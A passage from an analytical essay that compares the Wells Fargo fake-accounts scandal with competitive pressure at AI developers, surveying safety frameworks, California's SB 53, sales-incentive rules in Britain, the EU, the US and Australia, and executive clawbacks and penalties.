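It is good evidence that people inside these companies, including some who set the pace, see competition as a problem they can't solve alone, but weaker evidence that they would accept a limit that cost them money. Executives can sincerely want a common rule and still find it convenient to call for one while they continue without it. At Wells Fargo, the regional leaders who objected to the sales goals asked their own superiors to lower them. That request was riskier to make than a call for a common rule, and would have been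 simpler to grant.

### The parallel with Wells Fargo, link by link

Wells Fargo had a chain of pressure that ran from headquarters to individual bankers. Only parts of it are documented at AI developers:

| Link | Wells Fargo | AI developers | Evidence for a parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the target | Each branch and banker, every day | Mostly the company and its leaders, through launch dates and usage goals | Partial, mainly from OpenAI |
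| How staff are paid | Salary plus bonuses for sales | Salary plus shares | No known bonus for meeting a launch date or a safety goal |
| Who reports results | Bankers, who opened the accounts that counted | The company's own testers, with leaders making the decision | Strong on control, but no known case of invented results |
| Who might detect a breach | Internal monitors and a hotline | Staff, outside assessors and, recently, governments | Too new to judge |

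The difference in who has to meet the target may explain why changes to frameworks are more visible than violations of them. A banker who fell short of a personal target had no authority over the code. At an AI developer, the executives who feel pressure from rivals can also change the framework, so they have less need for anyone to falsify a test. The rivalry experiments don't fit this situation well either, because the participants had no rules they could rewrite.

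Pay is the least documented link. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's 2026 policy ties anyone's pay to safety. Shares have no threshold like the one in a banker's bonus plan, but they can still reward haste. Suppose an executive holds $2 million in shares, and skipping a test would allow an on-time launch that raises their value by 1%, or $20,000. If skipping the test also adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, her expected loss is $2,000. She gains on average by skipping it, even if the accident would cost other people billions. A junior tester with the same shares has much less reason to lie, since one test result rarely decides the launch date. Shares are therefore more likely to influence the people who can change the rules.

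Internal reporting depends on whether staff feel safe to speak. Korbak and his colleagues, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outsiders within the norms of their jobs. Their account is one side of a dispute in which they have an obvious interest, and it does not establish that OpenAI punished them for a safety warning. But an abrupt dismissal can discourage other staff from speaking up, whatever the reason for it.

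On paper, Anthropic's policy has some protections that could have helped Wells Fargo. Staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive outside the safety officer's chain of command. The board receives quarterly updates that cover even the reports the company could not substantiate, whereas Wells Fargo's directors did not get the total number of dismissals for years.

Safety frameworks are also becoming a legal requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Developers may revise their frameworks, but if they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Some breaches carry civil penalties. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to have such a framework.

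These duties may not cover the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, which matter most. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in a separate document. The companies may have separated these documents simply because the laws use their own definitions of risk, but the separation could let a company weaken its stricter voluntary promises while still complying with the law.

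So far, outsiders have mostly learned of problems after the damage was done. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it may have broken state and federal law. They listed warning signs from before the attack, such as disconnected monitoring systems, but drew them from quoted accounts rather than their own inspection.

OpenAI has since given outsiders earlier access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Korbak and his colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to abandon such work. Outside assessors are more like bank examiners than branch managers because their pay doesn't depend on a launch, but unlike bank examiners,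 they are there at the company's invitation.

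## Legal limits on sales incentives

Financial regulators have tried to limit the pressure to sell, mostly by restricting how banks and investment firms pay people to sell. These rules deal fairly well with bonuses that favour one product over another, but do much less about managers who demand more sales and get rid of people who don't deliver. By contrast, California's SB 53 doesn't limit AI developers' launch dates or usage goals.

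A regulator can ban a type of incentive, cap how much sales count towards pay, require part of pay to depend on quality, or let companies design their own plans under supervision. A ban is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can find a breach by reading the pay plan. But a company can often replace a banned bonus with a lawful one that has much the same effect, and the regulator is unlikely to notice without looking at how staff behave.

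### Bans on particular incentives

Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers. Customers pay advisers directly, so advisers no longer earn more by recommending the fund with the highest commission. But an adviser who charges a percentage of the money invested still earns more if a customer invests her money than if she uses it to pay off her mortgage. In *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2013), the FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, told firms to check whether their pay plans encouraged mis-selling, even where those plans were based on fees.

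The main objection to the ban is that people with small savings may lose access to advice. If advice costs £500 to provide, that is 0.25% of a £200,000 investment but 5% of a £10,000 one, and many people with £10,000 would rather go without. Customers also paid for advice under the old system, but through higher charges on the products instead of a separate bill. Whether people who now go without advice are worse off depends on how biased the advice was.

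The EU's MiFID II directive, which took effect in January 2018, forbids investment firms to pay or assess staff in ways that conflict with clients' best interests. The ban also covers sales targets, so a firm cannot avoid it by replacing a bonus for selling a favoured product with a quota. The directive's detailed rules also forbid pay that depends solely or mainly on sales figures.

The American ban is narrower. Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokerages to eliminate contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling specific securities, or types of securities, within a limited period. The ban was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) in August 2026. A brokerage may still offer a trip to Hawaii as a contest prize if the contest counts total sales and weights all products equally, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies sales contest restrictions for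 proposal to align suitability, Reg BI*.

The ban therefore removes a reason to push one fund over another, but leaves the pressure to sell something in place. It also covers only securities, so it would not have stopped Wells Fargo from setting quotas for checking accounts.

### Pay plans under supervision

The FSA let firms pay other sales staff for sales as long as the firms controlled the risk of mis-selling. It reviewed 22 banks, insurers and investment firms in 2010 and 2011, and found that 20 had incentive features that increased this risk. Eleven of the 20 were not managing it properly. A sample of 22 is too small to give a precise rate for the whole industry, but the results suggest that the problem was not limited to a few careless firms.

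The FSA was most worried about what it called a retrospective accelerator, where passing a target raises the pay for every sale in the period, including those already made. With an ordinary accelerator, the higher rate applies only to sales above the target. Suppose a salesperson earns £10 a sale, rising to £15 when she reaches 100 sales in a month:

| Sales in the month | Flat commission | Ordinary accelerator | Retrospective accelerator |
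|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | £990 | £990 | £990 |
| 100 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,500 |
| 101 | £1,010 | £1,015 | £1,515 |

The hundredth sale is worth £10 under the first two plans and £510 under the third, so the third is a form of threshold pay. One firm used such a plan to multiply bonuses by up to eight times. The FSA thought it very unlikely that any firm could control the resulting risk, and its guidance came close to banning this feature.

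Another firm reviewed salaries every quarter and moved staff between pay bands according to their sales. The highest band paid more than three times as much as the lowest. The FSA looked at advisers who were about to drop a band and found that several had made a lot of sales at the end of the quarter, some of them to relatives. One cut corners to rush through six sales in the last few days. The FSA gives no figures for advisers who were not at risk of dropping, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But these advisers faced a pay cut, which is closer to the pressure at Wells Fargo than anything in the loss-framing experiments.

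Several firms had added quality measures to their bonus plans, and the FSA's examples show how little these can achieve:

- At one firm, staff who gave poor advice lost their quarterly bonus but kept monthly bonuses that sometimes came to more than £7,000 over the same three months.
- Another had a "quality gateway" that staff could pass with any number of sales failed for incorrect advice, if their other scores were good enough.
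- A third doubled the bonus of anyone who made no more than one mistake, and treated hiding key facts from a customer as the same kind of mistake as misspelling a name.

Some firms took back commission when customers cancelled. One salesperson kept a £40,000 bonus after repaying £19,000, so about a third of the original bonus had come from sales that were later cancelled. The firm couldn't show that it had looked into why those customers cancelled. Taking back commission reduces the reward for a bad sale, but a salesperson who still keeps £40,000 may well carry on as before.

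The FSA preferred checks that sales staff couldn't control, such as mystery shoppers and calls to recent customers. It wanted the calls to test what customers had understood, because a satisfied customer may not know what the salesperson left out. Recordings also helped, including one in which staff planned to overcharge a customer and a salesperson said, "This is going to make my target".

In its guidance, the FSA anticipated that firms might cut bonuses and rely on pressure instead, and told them not to let the risk move into sales targets and performance management. This was good advice but is hard to enforce, because a bonus plan exists in writing and a manager's remark about someone's future at the firm usually doesn't. The FCA, which succeeded the FSA, was still directing firms to the guidance in July 2025, on its web page *Risks to customers from financial incentives*.

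The EU has similar guidelines for retail banking. They apply to staff at banks, lenders and payment companies who sell products such as deposits (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2016). The EBA's page *Guidelines on remuneration policies for sales staff* listed them as in force in July 2026. National supervisors must comply with such guidelines or explain why they don't, so the guidelines' effect depends a good deal on the supervisor.

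The EBA's *Report on the Application of the Guidelines on the Remuneration* (2021) lists fines and compensation among the costs that banks bear for mis-selling. Without guidelines, these costs may not be enough to make banks careful, because a sale counts in this quarter's results and the fine may come ten years later, when other people are running the bank.

The nearest US equivalent was *Detecting and Preventing Consumer Harm from Production Incentives* (2017), a bulletin that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued in late 2016. The bulletin collected the Bureau's earlier advice and gave examples from its inspections. In it, the Bureau accepted that reasonable incentives could benefit customers if companies monitored them properly. The Bureau withdrew the bulletin in May 2025 along with 66 other documents, arguing that much of its guidance had imposed burdens on companies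 without going through the formal process for making rules (CFPB, 2025).

The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the Bureau said it should not rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The withdrawal changes little legally, because the bulletin was never binding and the Bureau had already punished Wells Fargo under the general law against unfair and abusive practices before issuing it. But American banks no longer have a current statement of which pay plans the Bureau considers dangerous, and they may reasonably conclude that it is less interested in the subject.

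### Australia's cap on sales measures

Australian banks accepted a numerical cap without a law requiring it. Some wanted the whole industry to change together, because a bank that moved alone might become less competitive. But an agreement between banks about pay could have broken competition law, so their trade association commissioned an independent review from Stephen Sedgwick, a former senior public servant, and left each bank to decide whether to follow its recommendations.

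Sedgwick found too little evidence of systemic harm to justify banning all payments linked to products. In 2017 he recommended that banks stop rewarding staff directly or solely for sales, and that financial measures make up no more than 33% of a performance assessment. He also wanted much smaller bonuses, and later treated 50% of salary as the upper limit. Banks had until their 2020 performance year to comply.

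Westpac, one of the largest banks, had already dropped product-specific targets for its personal bankers and based half of their incentives on customer measures. Financial measures still determined the other half, well above Sedgwick's 33%.

In 2019 Kenneth Hayne's royal commission into financial misconduct told the banks to implement the recommendations in full. Hayne saw the problem as one of culture and behaviour, according to Bright Law, and proposed few detailed rules of his own for front-line pay. PwC (2019) contrasts this with his proposals for financial advisers, which included ending the old commission payments that earlier reforms had spared.

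By 2021, banks had changed their pay plans a great deal. Sedgwick (2021), in *Retail Banking Remuneration Review Final Report*, gives the lowest and highest weights that banks attached to financial measures:

| Role | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 0–45% | 0–30% |
| General sales staff | 8–100% | 0–35% |
| Home lenders | 10–85% | 13–35%, with one exception at 80% |
| Financial advisers | 13–40% | 0–25% |
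| Managers | 0–100% | 13–35% |

Accelerators linked to sales had disappeared, and some banks had stopped paying tellers bonuses. At most banks, staff shared a bonus pool based on company-wide results, so one extra sale made little difference to anyone's pay.

The cap is weaker than it appears from these numbers, partly because banks choose which measures to call financial. A few counted referrals as a "productivity" or "customer" measure, although a referral succeeded only if it led to a sale. If a bank gave financial results a 30% weight and such referrals 20%, sales would count for half. Sedgwick reclassified these measures as financial where he could, and found that most of the banks concerned were not far above 33%.

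Managers' discretion also weakens the cap. By 2021 most banks let managers decide the final rating, which makes ratings harder to game because nobody can calculate what one more sale will earn. But a manager who cares mostly about sales can give a good salesperson a good rating whatever the official weights are. Sedgwick calls the weights "meaningless" unless managers think in those proportions. He wanted banks to have people outside the sales line review managers' ratings, and was puzzled that a few banks didn't require any such review.

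### Pressure without a bonus

In 2017, Australian front-line staff told Sedgwick that performance discussions were more likely than their small bonuses to cause mis-selling, because they thought their jobs depended on sales. Wells Fargo's dismissed employees described their own motives similarly, but the Australian staff had less reason to make excuses because they had not been caught doing anything wrong.

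The 2021 review included a survey of sales staff and their managers, with about 13,760 responses. Most were positive; for example, 85% agreed that their manager put customers at the heart of decisions. But 43% thought their career progression depended mostly on sales, and 18% felt pressure to make sales that were bad for customers. If the respondents were typical, about 6,700 of the 37,000 people in these jobs felt that pressure.

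More than 30% also said their team used some kind of leaderboard showing who sold the most and the least, although all but one of the banks had told Sedgwick they no longer used formal leaderboards. He suggests that branches may have kept unofficial ones, or that staff in small teams know how everyone is doing. Staff at one or two banks reported rankings but still rated their employer as relatively focused on customers, so a ranking doesn't always create a sales culture.

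The survey was new in 2021, so it can't show whether the pressure had fallen since the old bonus plans. Only 37% of staff responded, and the larger banks sent it to their own employees, some of whom may have doubted the promise of anonymity. The survey also had no comparison group of banks that had kept their old plans. Sedgwick concludes that the reforms substantially reduced the risk of mis-selling. That is likely, given how much bonuses changed, but his evidence is about pay plans and staff opinions, and he criticises the banks for still not measuring whether customers end up with suitable products.

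The cap did not cover two sources of pressure. Many banks gave senior managers targets for increasing the bank's share of the mortgage market. Banks can't all gain share at once, and executives who fall behind have a reason to press the staff below them. Mortgage brokers also kept commissions based on loan size. The government chose to require brokers to act in the customer's best interests, although Sedgwick thought these commissions substantially increased the risk of mis-selling. A bank that can't pay its own lending staff for volume can rely more on brokers who are still paid that way.

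### Wells Fargo without product sales goals

On 13 September 2016, days after its $185 million settlement, Wells Fargo announced that it would end all product sales goals in retail banking from the start of 2017, as Fortune (2016) reported. It dropped them early, in October 2016, according to Banking Exchange.

A new pay plan followed in January. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that branch staff would no longer be paid for opening accounts and would receive more of their pay as salary. The rest would depend partly on how much customers used their accounts and on the branch's independently measured service scores. The plan also gave more weight to team results.

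This design was better than the old one because a banker who opened an account without permission would have to keep it active to benefit, and would then share the reward with the rest of the branch. Such measures can still fail. Bankers had already learned to fake the first deposit by moving customers' own money, and team goals may lead colleagues to pressure each other for results.

The limits also have to be tight. A former Los Angeles-area branch manager told Reuters that in 2014 the bank instructed managers to keep unfunded accounts below 27.5% and unactivated debit cards below 45% (Fortune, 2016). A branch that opened 200 accounts could have left 54 of them empty without breaking that rule. The former manager thought the limits were too high to bring serious reform.

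The new plan seems to have stopped the worst abuses, but not the pressure. The New York Times' *For Wells Fargo, Culture Change Is A Tough Sell*, which draws on interviews with 17 current and former employees, found no evidence that staff were still secretly opening accounts, but some workers had seen colleagues bend or break internal rules to meet performance goals. At a debt-collection office in Des Moines, the bank expected staff to handle 30 calls an hour and recover $34,000 in December, then 33 calls and $40,000 in January. Many missed the new targets. Ending product sales goals did not help these workers because their job was to collect debts.

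The bank later brought some incentives back. Its chief financial officer, Mike Santomassimo, said in early 2026 that it had to "tear down" the old incentive systems and rebuild them with proper controls. According to Banking Dive, incentives and marketing had returned about two years earlier.

Complaints of sales pressure have returned as well. In April 2025 the Committee for Better Banks, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reported that 84% of the branch workers it surveyed were worried about rising sales pressure, according to Labor Notes' *Wells Fargo Workers Push to Bring A Union to the Banking Industry*. The committee estimated that incentives made up almost as large a share of pay as before the scandal. Workers could also lose raises if they didn't push customers hard enough to open accounts or credit cards.

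The union was trying to organise Wells Fargo's branches at the time, so it had an interest in these findings. Worried workers were probably also more likely to answer, and workers can worry about pressure without having faked an account. But the same committee had helped employees expose the original scandal, when executives were dismissing similar complaints. The claim about the share of pay is the most useful because the bank could easily confirm or disprove it by publishing the figures.

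Workers at other banks have made similar complaints. In an earlier survey of 400 front-line workers at several large American banks, CWA reported that 90% faced consequences such as bullying or possible dismissal if they missed their performance targets.

Wells Fargo's financial advisers, who work in a separate division, still have a form of accelerator. Under the 2026 plan, they receive 50% of the revenue they bring in above $13,500 a month and a lower share below it. Kelly (2026), in *Wells Fargo bumps up pay hurdle for advisors*, reports that the firm is raising that threshold for the first time in about five years. Because the higher rate applies only to revenue above the threshold, a single sale that crosses it doesn't add hundreds of dollars to an adviser's pay. The American ban on quotas doesn't seem to apply, since the threshold depends on total revenue rather than on particular securities.

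The 2026 plan also pays advisers for cross-selling. They earn 0.15% of the balance in a customer's new checking account, or 0.25% if the account is linked to a personal credit line, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). An empty account earns them nothing, which is an improvement on past branch quotas. But advisers now have a reason to suggest a credit line to customers who don't need to borrow.

### The cost in lost sales

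Banks often object that sales will fall if they can't pay employees for them. Wells Fargo's experience gives this some support. Its deposits per branch are below those of its peers, and it opened more net new checking accounts in 2025 than in 2024, after incentives had returned. But its spending on advertising and promotion also rose 26% in 2025, to $1.09 billion. Until June 2025 the Federal Reserve limited the bank's total assets, which Santomassimo says kept it from marketing aggressively online. The scandal must have put off some customers too. These figures don't show how much of the slow growth came from the change in pay.

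Losing some of those sales also did no harm, because customers had never wanted the accounts. The effect on useful sales probably also depends on the kind of limit. Banning thresholds and accelerators may reduce them little, since the target bonus in Cadsby and colleagues' experiment led to more lying without significantly more real work. Banning all pay for sales goes further, and salespeople could respond by making less effort to find customers who would benefit.

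A bank could measure this fairly easily when it brings incentives back. It could restore them first at a few hundred randomly chosen branches and compare those with the rest, counting only accounts that customers still use a year later and phoning a sample of customers to ask whether they had wanted the accounts.

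## Clawbacks and personal penalties for executives

Limits on branch staff's pay don't affect the executives who set the sales goals. Those executives can collect bonuses for years before anyone discovers what staff did to meet the goals, so some companies and regulators try to make it possible to withhold or recover the money. Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after the executive earned it. Forfeiture, which British rules call malus, cancels pay that has been awarded but not yet paid out, while a clawback recovers pay the executive has already received.

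It is much easier for a company to cancel pay an executive hasn't yet received (forfeiture) than to recover pay it has already handed over (a clawback). By the time the company asks for money back, the executive may have spent it, paid tax on it or hired a lawyer to fight the claim. Deferring pay is useful mainly because it gives the company unpaid compensation that it can still cancel.

### Why past pay might change a decision

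In theory, an executive who could lose past pay has a reason to question a target before it does harm. Suppose an executive can add $200,000 to her bonus by raising a sales goal, but this creates a 5% chance of a scandal:

| What the company could take after a scandal | Chance that it would do so | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The extra $200,000 | 100% | $10,000 |
| $6 million of past and deferred pay | 100% | $300,000 |
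| $6 million of past and deferred pay | 50% | $150,000 |

She gains on average by raising the goal in the first and third cases. If the company can take back only the extra pay, her worst financial outcome is roughly what she would have had anyway. The threat of losing a larger sum can deter her, but only if she believes the company would take it.

The threat of a clawback can also give an executive who has already made a bad decision a reason to hide it until the recovery period ends. Executives may ask for higher salaries, too, to make up for the risk to their bonuses.

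### American rules based on the accounts

The two main American rules apply only when a company has to correct its accounts. The older one is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also made companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics. If a company restates its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and share-based pay received in the 12 months after the faulty report came out. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that they must repay even if someone else committed the misconduct. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce the section.

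Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022, goes further because it doesn't require any misconduct. It directs stock exchanges to require listed companies to recover executives' excess pay after an accounting restatement. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) justifies this as fair to shareholders, who should not have to pay for results the company never achieved. The rule covers pay from the previous three financial years and applies to all executive officers, including former ones and the heads of major business units.

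The company has to recover the difference between what each executive received and what they would have received under the corrected figures. Suppose an executive earns a $1 million bonus if annual profit reaches $100 million, and the company reports $101 million but later corrects this to $99 million. She has to return the whole $1 million. If her bonus had been 1% of profit, she would have to return only $20,000. Threshold pay therefore increases both what an executive can gain by slightly overstating profit and what she can lose when a small error is corrected.

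An executive who has to return a bonus must repay the pre-tax amount, even if she has already paid tax on it. If the bonus was tied to the share price, nobody knows exactly what the price would have been with correct accounts, so the company has to make a reasonable estimate, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Requirements for Clawback of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*.

The SEC also tried to stop companies from delaying a restatement to protect executives. The three-year clawback period runs back from the date when the board concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that it had to correct the accounts, unless a court or regulator ordered a correction earlier. Some companies objected that this would invite lawsuits over what a board should have known. The SEC accepted that risk because a fixed date, such as the filing of the corrected accounts, would let a company choose which years'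 pay could be clawed back.

Lawyers have disputed whether the SEC's clawback rule should cover small errors. The rule includes errors that were not material to the accounts when the company made them but have become material by the time they are corrected, according to Ballard Spahr's *SEC Adopts Executive Compensation Claw Back Rules* (2022). Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that this goes beyond what Congress authorised, because the statute refers to restatements caused by "material noncompliance". The SEC responds that corrections of these errors and corrections of errors that were material from the start both deal with material noncompliance.

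The recovery rule, Rule 10D-1, looks likely to survive the SEC's current plans to simplify pay reporting. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would revise how companies disclose clawbacks but does not list the rule among those it would amend. It would, however, limit most pay reporting to the chief executive and chief financial officer. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that companies must currently also report on their three other highest-paid executives. Under the proposal, investors might no longer see how a company pays someone like Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's Community Bank.

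### Rules that reach misconduct

Congress called for a broader rule in Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required six federal agencies to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions. The agencies proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them tried again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve or the SEC, but they have never finalized one. The 2016 version would have made the largest banks defer 60% of senior executives' incentive pay for at least four years. It would also have made large banks reserve the right to claw back pay for seven years after it vested, in cases of fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct that seriously harmed the bank.

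In March 2023, the Justice Department began a pilot program scheduled to last three years. Companies that settled criminal cases had to include compliance criteria in their pay plans. If they recovered pay from wrongdoers, or from supervisors who knew of the misconduct or deliberately ignored it, they could keep the money and deduct the same amount from their fines. In one of the first cases, the chemical company Albemarle received a reduction of about $763,000 for bonuses it had withheld, on a penalty of about $98 million. A saving of less than 1% gives a company little reason to fight its own executives over pay, though a larger recovery would have earned a larger reduction.

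British rules cover the kind of failure that happened at Wells Fargo. Large banks must be able to claw back bonuses from senior managers and other important risk-takers for at least seven years after awarding them. The banks must make reasonable efforts to recover the money if there is evidence of misbehaviour or a material error, or if the business suffers a material failure of risk management. The last trigger matters most for misconduct driven by targets, because a bank can use it to recover pay from an executive who supervised the business, without having to prove that she told anyone to cheat.

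In October 2025, British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses to four years, about half of what it had been, to make London more attractive to banks. Executives will therefore have less unpaid money at risk when a scandal takes years to come to light, and banks will have to rely more on clawbacks, which are harder to carry out than withholding unpaid bonuses.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 | Section 956, as proposed in 2016 | British bank rules |
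|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Restatement due to misconduct | Restatement, whoever is at fault | Fraud, misrepresentation or harmful misconduct | Misbehaviour, material error or failure of risk management |
| Who can lose pay | Chief executive and finance chief | All executive officers | Senior executives and major risk-takers | Senior managers and other major risk-takers |
| Period | 12 months after the faulty report | Three financial years | Seven years after pay vests | At least seven years after the award |

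### What Wells Fargo took back

Wells Fargo's board recovered far more than any of the American rules required. Wells Fargo (2017) put the total at more than $180 million and called the measures "among the largest in corporate history". The Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo list most of them:

| Date | Who lost pay | What the board took | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | John Stumpf, chief executive | Shares that had not yet vested | $41 million |
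| September 2016 | Carrie Tolstedt | Shares that had not yet vested | $19 million |
| February 2017 | Eight other senior executives | 2016 bonuses and up to half of a 2014 share award | $32 million |
| April 2017 | Stumpf | Pay he had received in March 2016 | $28 million |
| April 2017 | Tolstedt | Share options she had not used | $47 million |

These add up to about $167 million. The rest presumably came from the four Community Bank managers whom the board dismissed in February 2017.

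Wells Fargo said it was "clawing back" about $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt, but most of this was forfeited pay they had not yet received. Only $28 million, about a fifth of the combined amount and all of it from Stumpf, had clearly been paid out already. Recovery would probably have been much harder if the bank had paid its executives entirely in cash.

Tolstedt's stock options show why boards need to act quickly. She could already exercise them and sell the shares. In September 2016, the board threatened to dismiss her for cause unless she agreed within two days not to exercise them until the investigation ended. She agreed, and the board cancelled them the following April. Without that agreement, the bank might have had to pursue her for the money.

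For years, the board had been able to adjust executives' pay. In February 2014, the heads of risk and human resources told the board's pay committee that sales misconduct was no reason to reduce anyone's pay for 2013, and they gave similar advice a year later. In February 2016, several directors questioned whether Tolstedt should be paid like her colleagues. Stumpf insisted that she should, and the committee gave way. The board acted on 25 September 2016, 17 days after the settlements that made the scandal national news.

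Stumpf and Tolstedt had tens of millions of dollars at risk throughout the last years of the sales goals, yet neither abandoned the goals, which is a problem for the theory that clawbacks deter misconduct. They may have thought the board would never take the money. The board did take it, and the case is well known, so the same sums might deter other bankers more today. But those bankers might also conclude that a board acts only when a scandal becomes public.

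### Why an accounting trigger would have missed the scandal

Rule 10D-1 would not have helped in 2016, even if it had existed. It applies only if a company has to correct its financial statements, and the sales misconduct hardly affected the bank's. The 1.5 million suspicious deposit accounts produced about $2 million in fees, at a bank that earned more than $20 billion a year. According to the Independent Directors, the bank did not think the misconduct had a material effect on its financial statements. They noted that the people who broke the rules worked in branches and had no responsibility for financial reporting.

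The misconduct also inflated the average number of products per household that the bank reported to investors, but this figure was not part of the audited accounts. A company can therefore mislead investors about a very important number without having to restate its accounts.

The three-year limit would also have prevented the recovery of about a decade of executive pay, even after a restatement in 2016, because internal investigators had linked the misconduct to the sales goals in 2004.

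The board relied instead on the terms of its pay awards and on its power to dismiss executives for cause. It had strong reasons to use both in 2016, because Congress was holding hearings and shareholders were suing the directors. A board under less pressure could have let the executives keep the money without breaking any American rule on executive pay.

### Fines that shrank on appeal

The OCC, the regulator of national banks, pursued 11 former executives. Eight settled for a total of $43,175,000, according to the OCC. The other three fought the charges and paid almost nothing:

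| Executive | Role | Penalty agreed or ordered | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | $17 million | $17 million |
| James Strother | General counsel | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Four others | – | $3.9 million in total | $3.9 million in total |
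| Claudia Russ Anderson | Community Bank risk officer | $10 million | $0 |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

Tolstedt's figure comes from Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role*, and I calculated the amount for the four others by subtraction. The OCC ordered the last three penalties, totaling $18.5 million, in January 2025. It announced settlements with the auditors that April (OCC, 2025), and Russ Anderson's settlement followed in October. Together the three paid less than 1% of the original total.

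Nobody outside the OCC knows exactly why it gave up so much. Chris McNeil, the retired administrative judge who heard the cases, speculated to American Banker that the OCC didn't expect appeals courts to support it. Courts had become more hostile to agencies that try cases before their own judges. Russ Anderson's lawyers said the OCC had finally understood that its case had no merit, while the OCC maintained that all its actions were warranted. The settlements are consistent with either explanation, so they are weak evidence of whether the three deserved the original penalties.

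An executive in a future scandal may well decide to fight a penalty. Doing so is expensive, but Wells Fargo's insurance paid the lawyers. American Banker estimates that the three defences cost many tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million, which could be over twice what the OCC collected from everyone.

Russ Anderson still lost her job in 2017, and the OCC says the bank recovered millions of dollars of her pay. She told American Banker that the case overshadowed nine years of her life and made her fear bankruptcy. A long case can deter people even if it ends without a fine, but it is a crude deterrent because it burdens executives who did nothing wrong just as much.

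The board's pay decisions took about seven months and needed no trial, while the OCC's cases ended nine years after the scandal broke. But the board's faster process was less fair, because the directors had an interest in blaming others for the failures they were judging.

Wells Fargo's shareholders bore most of the financial cost. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil claims, according to the Justice Department. The pay that the board took back from executives and the OCC's fines on them total about $223 million, or 7% of the settlement. The recovered pay went back to the bank, and so to its shareholders, while the fines went to the US Treasury.

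### The only criminal conviction

Tolstedt was the only Wells Fargo executive whom prosecutors charged with a crime. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 12 months, arguing that prison would deter other executives tempted to "skirt the truth". Judge Josephine Staton instead sentenced her to three years of probation with six months of home confinement, a $100,000 fine and 120 hours of community service, as Banking Dive reported. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023) adds that the probation office had recommended probation.

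The conviction was for misleading the regulator. Setting goals that staff can't meet honestly is not a crime in itself, and it is hard to prove that an executive intended the fraud that followed. Executives could learn from the case to be honest with bank examiners, which would have helped at Wells Fargo, but the case gives them no direct reason to set lower goals.

### Whether clawbacks reduce misreporting

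Most research on clawbacks concerns American companies that adopted them voluntarily before Rule 10D-1, and measures the quality of their accounts. In 2013, Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin compared companies that had adopted clawbacks with similar companies that had not. The adopters had fewer restatements afterwards, and investors seemed to trust their earnings more.

Fewer restatements may mean fewer errors or fewer admissions of error. A company decides for itself whether to restate its accounts, and a clawback makes restating more expensive for the people involved in the decision. In an experiment published in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha asked financial executives how they would respond to an auditor who proposed a restatement. Executives with more pay at risk were less willing to agree, although a stronger auditor reduced the effect.

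Executives may also switch to methods that can't trigger a restatement. A manager who needs higher profits this quarter can book a sale too early, which breaks accounting rules, or cut the research budget, which doesn't. In 2015, Lilian Chan and colleagues used matched companies to compare the use of the two methods before and after companies adopted clawbacks. Accounting manipulation fell, but companies relied more on spending cuts and other business decisions to raise short-term earnings, so the combined use of both methods did not fall. Profitability and share prices rose at first, but the gains reversed after about three years.

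These studies can't fully separate the effect of a clawback from the effects of other traits of companies that choose to adopt one. A board that adopts a clawback voluntarily may also be tightening its controls in other ways. Rule 10D-1 reduces this problem for future research because it applies to nearly every listed company, but it also leaves few similar companies without clawbacks for comparison.

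The research on substitution is most relevant to sales quotas and launch dates. If executives can lose pay only over false accounts, they have no new reason to avoid other ways of reaching a target, such as pressing staff harder or shortening a safety test. None of these three studies tested a clawback for mis-selling or skipping safety checks, so there is little evidence on whether the broader British approach works better.

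### What a listed AI developer would have to recover

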